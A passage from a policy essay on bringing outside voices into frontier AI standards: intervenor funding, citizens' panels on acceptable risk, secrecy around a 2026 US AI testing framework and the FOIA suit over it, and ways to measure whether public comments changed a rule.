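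Negotiation suits only some questions. Developers, emergency planners and hospital security staff could usefully negotiate what an incident report contains, since each group knows what information it can supply or use. Negotiating a capability threshold is much harder to justify, because the parties would be making concessions on a risk that other people bear.

An outsider can tell that a negotiation is going wrong when developers settle points with officials between sessions, or when the public-interest members cannot say who authorised their concessions. If the agency rewrites the agreed text without giving reasons, the members learn that hiring a lawyer would serve them better next time than negotiating.

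### Paying outsiders to take part

Committees and negotiations favour people whose employers pay for their time. California has compensated outside groups in cases before its Public Utilities Commission since the 1980s. These groups, called intervenors, can submit evidence and question the utility's witnesses in cases about electricity prices, for example.

To qualify, the group must represent utility customers and show significant financial hardship. An association meets the hardship test if it shows that each member has little at stake compared with the cost of taking part, which is almost exactly the public's position on frontier AI.

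The group must also have made a "substantial contribution", meaning that the commission adopted at least part of the group's facts, legal arguments or recommendations. The group files a claim after the decision, and the commission sets hourly rates in line with the market. The utility pays the award and recovers the money from its customers. Awards total millions of dollars a year, and much of this goes to a few experienced organisations, notably The Utility Reform Network.

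The contribution test produces a useful record because the commission must explain in writing what each paid group changed. NIST published nothing comparable about AI 800-1. But the commission's record is weak evidence about the programme as a whole, because it leaves out groups that made a good argument and lost, and it cannot show whether officials would have reached the same decision anyway. Paying groups afterwards also excludes charities that cannot wait for the money. The state auditor found in 2013 that the commission often missed its legal deadline for deciding claims.

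The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission decides on funding for participants before the hearing. Its Participant Funding Program began in 2011 and is open to Indigenous communities, non-profit organisations and members of the public. Applicants can qualify if they have a direct interest in the project, such as living nearby, if they have Indigenous or local knowledge, or if they can offer distinctive information that would help the commission. A review committee from outside the regulator recommends who should get the money, and the nuclear industry pays for the programme through fees. The programme is smaller than California's. Awards for one hearing typically total tens or hundreds of thousands of Canadian dollars, divided among several applicants.

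There is less evidence of effect in Canada. Funded groups submit technical reports and appear at hearings, so the money clearly increases participation. It is harder to establish whether it changes licences, because the commission does not have to find that a group contributed to its decision. On balance, Canada's payment timing and California's record would work well together. An agency could pay half in advance and the rest when the group delivers usable work, and publish what it did with that work whether or not it agreed.

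### What a fund for one AI standard would cost

Suppose a state agency took eight months to write a binding rule on testing models for cyberattack, and funded a patients' group, a consumer organisation, a trade union and a civil rights group. The hours and rates below are assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experts | 4 groups × 150 hours × $250 | $150,000 |
| The groups' own staff | 4 groups × 100 hours × $100 | $40,000 |
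| Travel and meetings | 4 groups × $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Independent tester, shared by all four | 200 hours × $250 | $50,000 |
| Administration | 15% of the items above | $37,500 |
| **Total** | | **$287,500** |

The hourly rate for experts is the least certain number, given what AI companies pay. At $500 an hour, the total would be $517,500, not far above the $405,000 that an average federal advisory committee cost in 2014, before adjusting for inflation. Split among five large developers, the lower estimate of $287,500 comes to $57,500 each, or about 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

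It is unclear whether the fees that large developers owe under New York's RAISE Act could be used to fund outside groups, so a legislature that wants to fund them this way should say so in the statute. A compulsory levy is better than voluntary donations, because a consumer group that receives $50,000 directly from a developer knows the developer can stop giving the next year.

Groups that depend on an agency for funding may try to please it. In the 1970s the US Federal Trade Commission paid groups to take part in its rulemaking, and critics complained that much of the money went to groups that supported what its staff already wanted. Congress restricted the programme in 1980 and later repealed it. An AI agency could let a separate body choose the recipients, as in Canada, and reserve some money for first-time applicants. It should worry if the same few groups win every award, if nobody it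 funds ever criticises its drafts, or if the experts it pays for cannot see the test results they are meant to assess.

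## Citizens' panels on acceptable risk

An agency that wants to know how much risk the public would accept can ask a citizens' panel, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The experts who design the tests cannot answer that question for the public, and a patients' group that receives public money to help write a standard can speak only for patients.

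### From a test result to a cut-off

In the hypothetical trial described earlier, a model's help raised the number of novices who completed a dangerous laboratory step from 10 in 100 to 20 in 100, an uplift of 10 percentage points. Groups of this size give an imprecise estimate, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to about 20 points.

Suppose developers must hold back any model with an uplift above 15 points. An agency that goes by the best estimate will allow the release, while one that wants to be confident that the true uplift is below 15 points will refuse it. Both have read the trial correctly, but they disagree about whether the developer or the public should have the benefit of the doubt.

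Somebody also had to choose 15. To judge whether it is too high, people need to know how much harm a given uplift might do. Suppose 50 people a year seriously attempt the step, and each one who completes it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic. At the trial's success rates, five would succeed each year without the model and ten with it, so the model would add a 1 in 20,000 chance of a pandemic each year. Specialists could dispute all of these numbers, but even if they agreed on them, they could not show that this added risk is tolerable.

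Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on the benefit. People might accept the risk from a model that speeds up vaccine research and reject it from one that mainly writes advertisements. It also depends on who is exposed. A developer's customers get most of the benefit, while a pandemic might kill the most people in places with the weakest hospitals, perhaps in countries where few people use the model.

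Published thresholds seldom show this reasoning. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), companies had based their thresholds on what a model can do and did not seem to set any for the level of risk. Capabilities are easier to test, but thresholds based on them don't show how much danger the company meant to allow. One attempt to define intolerable risk, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drew on two workshops with representatives of academia, industry, civil society and government, including Chris Meserole, who heads the developers' Frontier Model Forum. It makes sense to ask these people about tests, but they are the organised stakeholders who are usually consulted.

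### How a panel works

The agency begins by writing the question and announcing what it will do with the answer. A panel could answer a question such as "At which of these levels of risk should a developer have to hold back a model, and which benefits would change your mind?" The question "What should we do about AI?" is too broad.

The organisers might then post 10,000 invitations to random addresses and receive 300 offers to take part. From these they draw perhaps 40 names, using quotas to make the panel resemble the population. The usual criteria include age, gender, education, place of residence and migration background, according to Bürgerrat's *Catching the deliberative wave* (2020). If 30% of adults are over 60, for example, they get 12 of the 40 seats. People who volunteer to discuss AI probably care about it more than people who throw the letter away, and quotas for age do not correct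 this. Paying members helps, as does asking volunteers on the reply form what they think of AI and setting quotas for their answers.

Members need a briefing that people on different sides have checked, and they need to question experts who disagree with each other. Trained facilitators run the small-group discussions so that the most confident members do not dominate. Members then write recommendations, vote on them and record any dissent. The agency should have to reply to each recommendation in writing by a fixed date.

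A citizens' panel is similar to a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organisers of a deliberative poll survey a random sample before and after a process like a panel's and measure how opinions have changed. The method can also reduce polarisation on complex policy questions, though not on mainly symbolic ones. For setting a threshold, a panel's written recommendations are more useful because the agency needs to know people's reasons and conditions, but adding the two surveys costs little.

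The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that citizens' juries and panels met for an average of 4.1 days over five weeks. It also found that nearly half of all deliberative processes with a known preparation time took at least 12 weeks to prepare. Twelve weeks of preparation and five of meetings would take about four months, which would fit within an eight-month timetable for a binding rule if the agency started work on the panel and the rule at the same time.

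Citizens' assemblies are too slow for an emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum essay, argues that they are well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear, and that their slowness is an asset in this role because it doesn't require them to diagnose an urgent technical incident.

A panel's cost depends heavily on its size and on what else the agency buys. Paying 40 members $200 a day for four days would come to $32,000, and recruitment, facilitators, travel and briefing materials would probably cost several times as much. The British project described next cost £220,000, but that included a national survey and several other exercises.

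### The mitochondrial donation dialogue

In January 2012 two ministers asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics in the UK, to find out what the public thought of mitochondrial donation. This is a way to prevent serious inherited diseases caused by faulty mitochondria, parts of the cell with a little DNA of their own. Doctors move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg or embryo into a donor's healthy one, so the child has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA on to her own children. The law allowed this in research but not in treatment.

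According to *Research into Policy*, the HFEA had already set up a separate expert panel to assess whether the techniques were safe and effective, and the panel reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The public therefore did not have to answer those questions. Participedia, an online collection of participation cases, describes the public project's five strands in detail.

| Strand | Who took part | Result |
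|---|---|---|
| Workshops | About 90 people in three cities, each group meeting twice | Broad support, with conditions |
| Survey | 979 people, interviewed face to face | Over half very or fairly positive |
| Public meetings | 92 people who chose to come | Mostly positive |
| Online questionnaire | 1,836 people and organisations that chose to reply | Slightly more against than for |
| Focus group and interview | Seven people affected by the disease | Wanted families to have the choice |

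The organisers recruited workshop members from a broad range of ages, incomes and family circumstances. Each event lasted five hours. On the opening day, members learned the biology from a scientist, a cartoon video and a quiz called "bluff your way in biology". When they came back, a bioethicist joined them to discuss identity and changes that pass to later generations. Members voted three times that day so the organisers could see whether opinions changed. The organisers paid members at the end.

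Participants supported the techniques on several conditions. They wanted more evidence on safety, treatment only in a regulated setting, counselling for parents and fair access through the National Health Service. They also wanted doctors to use the techniques only to help people have healthy children. A list of conditions like this is much more useful to an official than the percentage of people in favour.

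The gap between the workshops and the questionnaire probably arose mainly because people chose whether to answer the questionnaire, unlike the face-to-face survey, and organised opponents were encouraging replies. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre, a Catholic institute, circulated points to consider under each of the seven questions and advised supporters to answer in their own words. This was legitimate, but it means that the questionnaire measured who was motivated to reply. Watermeyer and Rowe (2013), in *Evaluation of the project*, attribute the gap to workshop participants being able to ask questions and think for longer, whereas questionnaires tend to collect reflex answers. However, people in the face-to-face survey had no time to deliberate either, and over half of them were positive.

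The HFEA agreed its advice at a meeting in public on 20 March 2013. The advice, *Mitochondria replacement consultation*, reports broad support and recommends safeguards that reflect the workshops' conditions. It covers public opinion and safety in separate chapters. Parallel Parliament's *Mitochondria replacement* (2013) records that in July the government said it "largely" accepted the advice while recognising that many respondents had ethical reservations.

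Officials then published draft regulations and asked for comments on the details. They received 1,857 responses, but according to the UK government, four out of five only gave a view for or against the principle. Parliament approved the regulations on 24 February 2015, and the HFEA updated its code of practice that autumn.

Humphris-Bach (2015), in *Public dialogue*, calls the public's views crucial to the change in the law. She worked for Sciencewise, the government programme that paid £72,000 of the cost. Her claim is hard to test because the expert panel and the patients' charities were also influential. Watermeyer and Rowe are favourable too, but they judged value for money largely by how highly the participating organisations thought of the project. They also recorded complaints. The project included only one patient focus group, and some people at the Cardiff workshop doubted that anyone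 would act on what they said.

The case has a more basic limit as a precedent for frontier AI, because the HFEA asked members whether Parliament should permit the treatment and did not ask them to choose a level of risk. Parents considering the treatment could also decide for themselves whether to take the risk, but nobody can make that choice about a pandemic.

### Panels on AI so far

No agency appears to have used a citizens' panel to set a frontier AI standard. The closest examples are panels that public bodies have held on medical AI and on broader questions about democracy.

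In June 2026 the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published research to inform future rules on AI in healthcare. The research drew on public deliberative sessions held by the Health Foundation, a charity, and on the regulator's own surveys and a call for evidence that received 760 responses. According to the MHRA (2026), people strongly supported checking products for safety after they are in use, and wanted tight rules balanced against speed so that patients benefit sooner. The research was to inform a commission's recommendations to the regulator. The timing is a good model because the public was consulted before the rules existed. However, the announcement combines the views of the public, health workers and industry, so readers cannot tell what participants in the deliberative sessions concluded.

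The European Commission convened a three-month panel on democratic resilience, with about 150 people chosen by lot from all 27 member states. They met for three sessions and made 23 recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. AI was one of many subjects, including social media and civic education, and the recommendations were not meant to define what makes an AI model dangerous.

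Researchers and companies have run their own citizens' panels on AI. In November 2025, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Geneva brought together 40 citizens from French-speaking Switzerland, who produced 20 proposals on AI. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) contains the proposals and a survey of 734 residents. Meta has worked with Stanford on deliberative polls about how chatbots should behave. Such exercises can show that ordinary people are able to discuss AI, but no regulator has promised to respond to their results, and a company that commissions one decides what to ask and what to do with the result.

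### Objections and replies

Critics worry first about framing, because whoever writes the briefing may decide the outcome. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) supports this concern with a March 2026 survey at Harvard University of 89 people who attended an event built around the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among people new to the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience chose to come, and the event was not a citizens' panel, but panel members will mostly be new to the subject and may be swayed just as easily.

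The usual safeguard against biased briefing materials is to let opponents check them. The HFEA's oversight group ranged from supporters of mitochondrial donation to people who opposed all embryo research. An agency could also test for framing effects by giving half the panel a briefing that opens with the benefits and the other half one that opens with the risks. If the halves choose very different cut-offs, the framing influenced the result, and the agency should say so. With only 20 people in each half, the agency could detect only a large difference.

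A panel's small size makes it a poor way to measure public opinion. If 24 of 40 members (60%) favour a strict threshold, support in the whole population could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%, even if the sample were perfectly random. With 150 members, the range narrows to about 52% to 68%. A panel's value lies instead in the reasons and conditions its members give. The HFEA sensibly ran a survey of nearly 1,000 people as well to measure opinion.

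Simulating more citizens with AI would be cheaper than recruiting them, but it does not seem to work yet. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tried to reproduce a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Among real participants who took a side, support for finishing them rose from 57% to 59%. After debating, support fell from 47% to 44% in one set of simulated citizens and from 69.5% to 45% in another.

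The objection about expertise is partly a misunderstanding, since nobody should ask a panel to design an uplift trial. It is stronger when members need a risk estimate and experts disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Its survey found that many AI experts knew little about core safety concepts, though the paper plainly reflects the view that scepticism about the risk is dangerous.

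An agency can avoid some of this disagreement by asking the panel conditional questions, such as what it would want if the added risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, 1 in 20,000 or 1 in a million. Experts can then debate which figure is closest to the truth. There is also some evidence that lay people do not see the subject very differently from experts. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found that American voters and experts grouped the likelihoods of AI risks in broadly similar ways, although voters connected misuse more closely with political and economic harm.

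Finally, a panel normally cannot bind the agency, as the sceptics in Cardiff suspected. Some reformers want to give panels a more formal role. The options in *Eight ways to institutionalise deliberative democracy* include laws that require public deliberation before certain kinds of decision, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a proposal for a permanent British assembly on AI.

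Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, goes further and proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would select three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow, and developers would have to adopt one of them to qualify for federal contracts. That would give the council real influence without placing a new legal duty on developers. But CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, would play a central part in preparing the training materials and would assess the candidate documents, so the more power the council had, the more serious the worry about framing would be.

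There are also reasons not to make the panel's choice of threshold binding. The 40 members are no more accountable to voters than the officials are, and new evidence might overturn their choice within months. It would be better for the agency to print the panel's preferred cut-off beside its own in the draft standard and explain any difference before the comment period opens.

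## When the standard or its evidence is secret

An agency can print a panel's cut-off beside its own only if people are allowed to read the draft. Frontier AI standards deal with weapons, cyberattacks and unreleased products, so some of the material behind them should stay secret. But officials often justify keeping a whole document secret with a reason that applies to only a few of its pages.

### Attack methods, trade secrets and criteria

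Suppose an agency tests whether a model can break into hospital networks. The agency's file describes 40 simulated attacks, one of which uses a flaw that hospitals have not yet fixed. The file also includes the developer's notes on how it trained the model and which customers will get it first. Finally, it contains a rule that any model that completes more than 20 of the attacks may be released only to selected customers until hospitals have improved their defences.

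Publishing an unfixed flaw in software that hospitals use would help criminals immediately, so the agency should withhold it at least until hospitals have installed a patch. Publishing a developer's training notes would help its rivals, and a company that expects leaks may stop submitting models to a voluntary programme. But protecting those notes doesn't justify hiding what officials concluded from them.

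The limit of 20 attacks is different, because knowing it doesn't help anyone break into a hospital or copy a product. Hiding the limit from the public also won't stop a developer who knows it from training its model to score 19. Hiding the 40 attacks from developers as well as the public would work better, just as examiners publish the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions. If the reasoning behind a limit exposes a weakness, such as which hospital systems would fail first, officials can withhold that reasoning and still publish the limit.

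| What the agency withholds | Good reason | What the reason does not cover | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack methods | A reader could use them to do harm | The limit, and who applies it | When defenders have fixed the flaw; perhaps never for a biological method |
| Trade secrets | Rivals would gain, and companies would submit less | What officials decided, and why | Often at the product's release |
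| Criteria | Officials need some privacy while they draft | Criteria that officials already apply | When officials start to use them |

New York exempts whole incident reports from its public records law without separating these kinds of information. Many technical standards are behind paywalls for a different reason, to raise money.

### What the June order asked for

President Trump set up the federal testing arrangement on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model they were building counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

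The government could have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer released it to those other partners. Press accounts often describe this as 30 days before release, which sounds like public release. If partners were due to receive a model on 1 October and the public on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September.

The order classified the process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and left the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models were covered. It did not classify the framework itself, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that it did not require publication either, so the White House could choose whether to publish it. The White House finished the framework by 1 August and, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, did not plan to release it.

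According to Fortune (2026), the companies at a White House meeting accepted the arrangement, while the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Some details leaked, and Axios reported that the government would store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. An attacker learns almost nothing from these details, but they might reassure a worried reader.

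CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results, or even disclose that one took place. The public knows OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review because chief executive Sam Altman chose to mention it.

The order ruled out compulsory licensing. But ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) says Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had to switch both models off worldwide. The department cited a security concern but did not disclose what it was. The concern was later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The two sides then negotiated in private for 18 days. The department acted under export controls,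 not the June order, but a developer that had watched this would think carefully before declining a voluntary review.

### Can secret criteria earn confidence?

Critics point out that regulators do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test the safety of cars. Semafor makes the same comparison before defending the administration. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said that the public cannot judge whether the benchmarks are any good or see who is shaping the framework. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* adds that people may suspect political favouritism when a model passes and political revenge when one fails. Developers therefore also have a reason to want the criteria published, since they can't otherwise show that they passed on merit.

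People need to see the test results as well as the criteria. In the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd raised reports that the federal testing centre had stopped publishing its findings because it was told to.

The other main complaint is that developers did not know what the government wanted. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staff member wrote in June that even the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it, so it would refuse any request for a general release. The essay carries a disclaimer that it does not give OpenAI's view, which suggests some connection with the company. It was also written before the framework was finished. By August the invited companies had seen the text, and the complaint applied mainly to everyone else.

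Most open-source developers were among those left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A large developer that has read the definition of a covered model can plan its release around it, while a small developer has to guess what the definition says. Small developers may soon need to know, because the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

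The science of testing these models is immature, as Semafor's columnist argued in comparing it with the early years of flying. Defenders answer that this leaves little to publish yet, but it is a reason to label the text a draft. NIST published its misuse guidelines twice while they were unfinished, and outsiders improved them. Officials who already apply unfinished criteria to real models also have less excuse for hiding them than officials who are still drafting.

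The columnist's better argument is that early access lets the government learn early what new models can do, which helps with cyber defence and offence. If a test shows that a model can break into a common banking system, officials need time to get the system repaired before anyone else finds out. But this supports withholding only the test result. The deadline for submitting a model, the official who decides, and the consequences of crossing the threshold can be public without revealing that result.

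Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, made the same distinction when he told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. A White House official told TechRadar that being unclassified did not mean the government would broadcast something to everyone. The remark describes a practice of withholding unclassified information but gives no reason for it.

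### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on 7 August and sued on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Its lawyers argued that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already under review (*Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order a full search by 15 September and the release of every non-exempt record by the end of the month, with an index justifying each refusal.

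The government's first response came quickly, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found very little in its 132 pages. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of record. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of those records, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, gives the details.

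| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privilege for official deliberation and advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

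The office released none of the records, but the index shows that the government claimed commercial secrecy only for the messages about partners, not for the framework. The government said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. The index also lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, though Protect Democracy had asked for them.

FOIA generally lets an agency withhold a record only if it foresees a specific harm from disclosure, and requires it to release any part that it can reasonably separate from the rest. The office claimed that nothing was separable. That is believable for a list of customers but less so for every line of a seven-page framework. A judge can settle the question by reading the document in private.

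Since *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the deliberative process privilege has covered advice given before a decision but not the policy an agency finally adopts. If the framework was complete by 1 August, the government would have difficulty calling it deliberative. But the government also claimed the separate presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents, and courts tend to defer to officials on national security.

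Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. Later that month the White House replaced Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who had carried out the June order (Hindustan Times, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and have promised to investigate AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who called the secrecy disappointing, is reworking a bill to add audits and more incident reporting (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Congressional committees can demand documents and read classified ones, so the new majority may see the framework before the public does.

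### Giving outsiders a partial view

The simplest arrangement is a public standard with a restricted annex. In the hospital example, the limit of 20 attacks would go in the standard and the 40 attacks in the annex. Officials will be tempted to move awkward decisions into the annex too. To prevent this, the agency can bind itself to put every duty and limit in the public text, and publish the annex's table of contents.

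The agency can publish a redacted summary of test results that gives the model's name, the date, the score, the limit and the decision. If the test uncovered a flaw, the agency can delay the summary until there is a patch. The agency should write the summary itself, because a developer would be tempted to redact anything embarrassing.

Some people outside government could also read the annex. A public-interest group might nominate a representative for the government to vet and clear. She could tell the drafters that the 40 attacks leave out ransomware, which locks a hospital's files until it pays. But the government chooses whom to clear, and vetting can take months. She also can't tell the group's members what she read, so they have to trust her, much as they were asked to trust the officials. It would help if she could at least say publicly which part of the annex she objects to.

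An independent reviewer can tell the public more. In 2016 David Anderson, then the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined secret evidence on whether the intelligence agencies needed four powers to collect data in bulk. While Parliament was still debating the bill on those powers, he reported publicly that the agencies had proved their case for three of them but not yet for the fourth. His technical adviser had worked for GCHQ, one of those agencies. It is similarly difficult to find independent experts in AI, since many of the people able to judge a secret test have worked for a developer.

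### How nuclear regulators divide the text

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally publishes its safety guides in draft and takes comments from anyone. But it withholds "safeguards information", such as details of a plant's guards and alarms, under section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1980. The section allows this only where disclosure could significantly increase the likelihood of theft or sabotage, and it requires the NRC to use the minimum restrictions needed.

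The division is clearest in the "design basis threat", the attack that a nuclear plant must be able to repel. The public regulation describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may have help from an insider and may use a vehicle bomb. Restricted guidance covers details such as their numbers and weapons. The NRC strengthened these requirements in 2003 by order, without public comment. In 2005, Congress told it to write a rule. Commenters asked the NRC to require plants to defend against attacks from the air. It refused and gave its reasons, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2009. People could therefore argue about a major question of acceptable risk without learning anything useful to an attacker.

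Members of the public could not argue about the number of attackers a nuclear plant must defend against, although that number is also a judgement about risk. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the restricted part of the standard in their place. It reported in 2006 that staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had made changes after hearing from industry, which created the appearance that the staff had considered what plants could feasibly defend against and not just the threat.

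Whoever produced the safeguards information, often the NRC's staff, first decides who may see it. In a licensing case, an outsider must need it for a specific objection, have the skill to use it and pass a background check. If the staff refuse because they see no need, the outsider normally has five days to take the dispute to the judge or panel hearing the case. Anyone else can file a FOIA request, appeal within the agency and then sue. But winning is difficult. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's refusal to give a local group a closed hearing on the risk of an attack on spent fuel at California's Diablo Canyon plant.

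An AI agency could adopt the annex, the minimum-restriction rule and the quick appeal, but it usually has less reason to keep the threshold secret. An attacker who knows that a plant must be able to repel five people can bring six, but knowing that a model is allowed to complete 20 of 40 simulated attacks doesn't give a hacker a comparable advantage.

### A test for each passage

Before withholding any part of a draft, an official who did not write it should answer these questions in writing:

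1. **What could a reader do with this passage that she cannot do now?** If the official can't name a specific harm, the agency should publish it.
2. **Who has already read it?** If developers have, the official must explain why it would be more dangerous in other hands.
3. **Would removing a name, number or technical step be enough?** If so, the agency should publish the rest.
4. **Does the passage set a duty or say how much danger is acceptable?** If so, it belongs in the public text, and only the supporting detail can go in the annex.
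5. **When will the reason lapse?** The agency should set a date to release the passage or justify withholding it again.
6. **Who can overrule the decision?** The agency should name someone outside the drafting team and give a deadline for the answer.

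## Checking whether participation changed anything

Participants influence a standard only if its text differs from what it would have been without them. An agency can publish its draft, read every comment and hold a dozen workshops without changing a word. Afterwards it will probably report how many people took part, because attendance is easy to count. In the dispute over the EU's code of practice, both sides argued mostly about attendance, one counting participants and the other counting meetings.

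*The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019) points out that American law gives the public a right to participate in rulemaking but not to influence the result. Even if an agency is right to refuse every request, it should be able to show which requests it refused and why.

### Following a request through the drafts

Political scientists usually measure influence by having people read the comments and the draft and final versions of a rule, then record what changed. An agency can do the same for guidance, and so can an outsider if the documents are public.

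1. Keep a dated copy of every draft, starting with the first one that anyone outside the agency saw. Before comments open, officials should also list the changes they already plan to make.
2. Break each letter into separate requests. For each one, record the topic, the sender, whether it would make the standard stricter or looser, and whether it asks for a change of substance or only for clearer wording. Include requests to leave a passage alone, or a group that successfully defends a strict threshold will seem to have achieved nothing.
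3. Compare each request with the final text and mark it as accepted, partly accepted, refused or unclear.
4. Where the agency refused, look for a reason that answers the argument. "We considered all comments" doesn't count.
5. Ask participants which requests mattered most to them, and ask the drafters what changed their minds.

Tracing requests is feasible for a typical technical draft. If 70 organisations comment, each makes five requests, and each request takes ten minutes to trace, one person would need about 58 hours. Having a second person code everything separately is worthwhile because readers often disagree about whether a vague new sentence grants a request. That brings the total to 117 hours, or about three working weeks.

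Interviews should come last because people tend to remember their own conduct favorably. Research that Yackee reviews, for example, finds that officials often see themselves as responsive to interest groups. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of influence, since the people who liked the EPA's negotiated rules could have been just as happy with a text the agency had already planned.

### When the text matches for another reason

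The main mistake is to treat a match between a request and the final text as proof that the request caused the change. Officials may already have planned the change, as is possible for some of the changes between NIST's drafts on misuse risk. They may also have made it because of new research or an instruction from the White House. *Public Pressure Campaigns and Bureaucratic Policymaking* (Judge-Lord, 2021) therefore distinguishes success, which means getting the result you wanted, from influence, which means causing it.

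An agency can also create matches deliberately. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, notes that agencies may propose more than they want so they can appear responsive later. An agency that wants 20 hours of expert testing could propose 40, wait for developers to object, and then reduce the figure to 20 as an apparent concession.

Wagner, Barnes and Peters, whose study of air pollution rules appears below, doubted that agencies could protect the public by starting with an overly strict proposal. Courts judge each objection to a rule on its own merits, so an agency can't defend a requirement by saying it met industry halfway. This argument is sound for binding rules, but courts rarely review guidance, so an agency issuing guidance is much freer to bargain this way.

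A match between a commenter's request and the final standard is stronger evidence of influence if the request was unusual, the draft had the opposite provision, and the agency gives the commenter's argument as its reason. The list of planned changes helps most, because it shows roughly what officials would have done without the comments. But officials could add changes they only expect people to request, so they should give the list to someone outside the drafting team before the comment period opens.

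### An invented example

Suppose an agency publishes draft guidance on testing models for cyberattack. Developers and their trade associations request 60 changes, all of which would loosen the draft, and public-interest groups request six, all of which would tighten it. The agency accepts half of each group's requests.

| | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 60 | 6 |
| Accepted | 30 | 3 |
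| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the 33 changes | 91% | 9% |
| Accepted, but already on the agency's list | 12 | 0 |
| Success rate without those requests | 18 of 48 (38%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

The agency accepted requests from both sides at similar rates, but ten changes loosened the guidance for every one that tightened it. The agency should ask why public-interest groups made so few requests, and the answer is probably that they could not pay anyone to write more. If the success rates had been very unequal, the agency should instead have examined how its staff read letters from different senders.

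The last row shows that industry did slightly worse per request than the other groups when the 12 changes officials had already decided on are excluded. But six public-interest requests are too few to support much of a conclusion, since one more acceptance would have raised the rate from 50% to 67%.

These figures don't measure how important each change was. If 29 of industry's 30 successes corrected definitions and the other doubled the number of simulated attacks a model may complete before the developer must hold it back, that one change matters more than the other 29 combined. Someone should rate the importance of each request before finding out who sent it.

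### What researchers found in US rules

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011) is the most detailed study of a set of technical standards. Wagner, Barnes and Peters examined 90 EPA rules limiting toxic air pollution, each for a different industry, such as boat manufacturing or coke ovens. They counted the EPA's contacts with outsiders before it published each proposal and the comments it received afterward. The EPA had recorded a great many of the early contacts, though it had no legal duty to do so.

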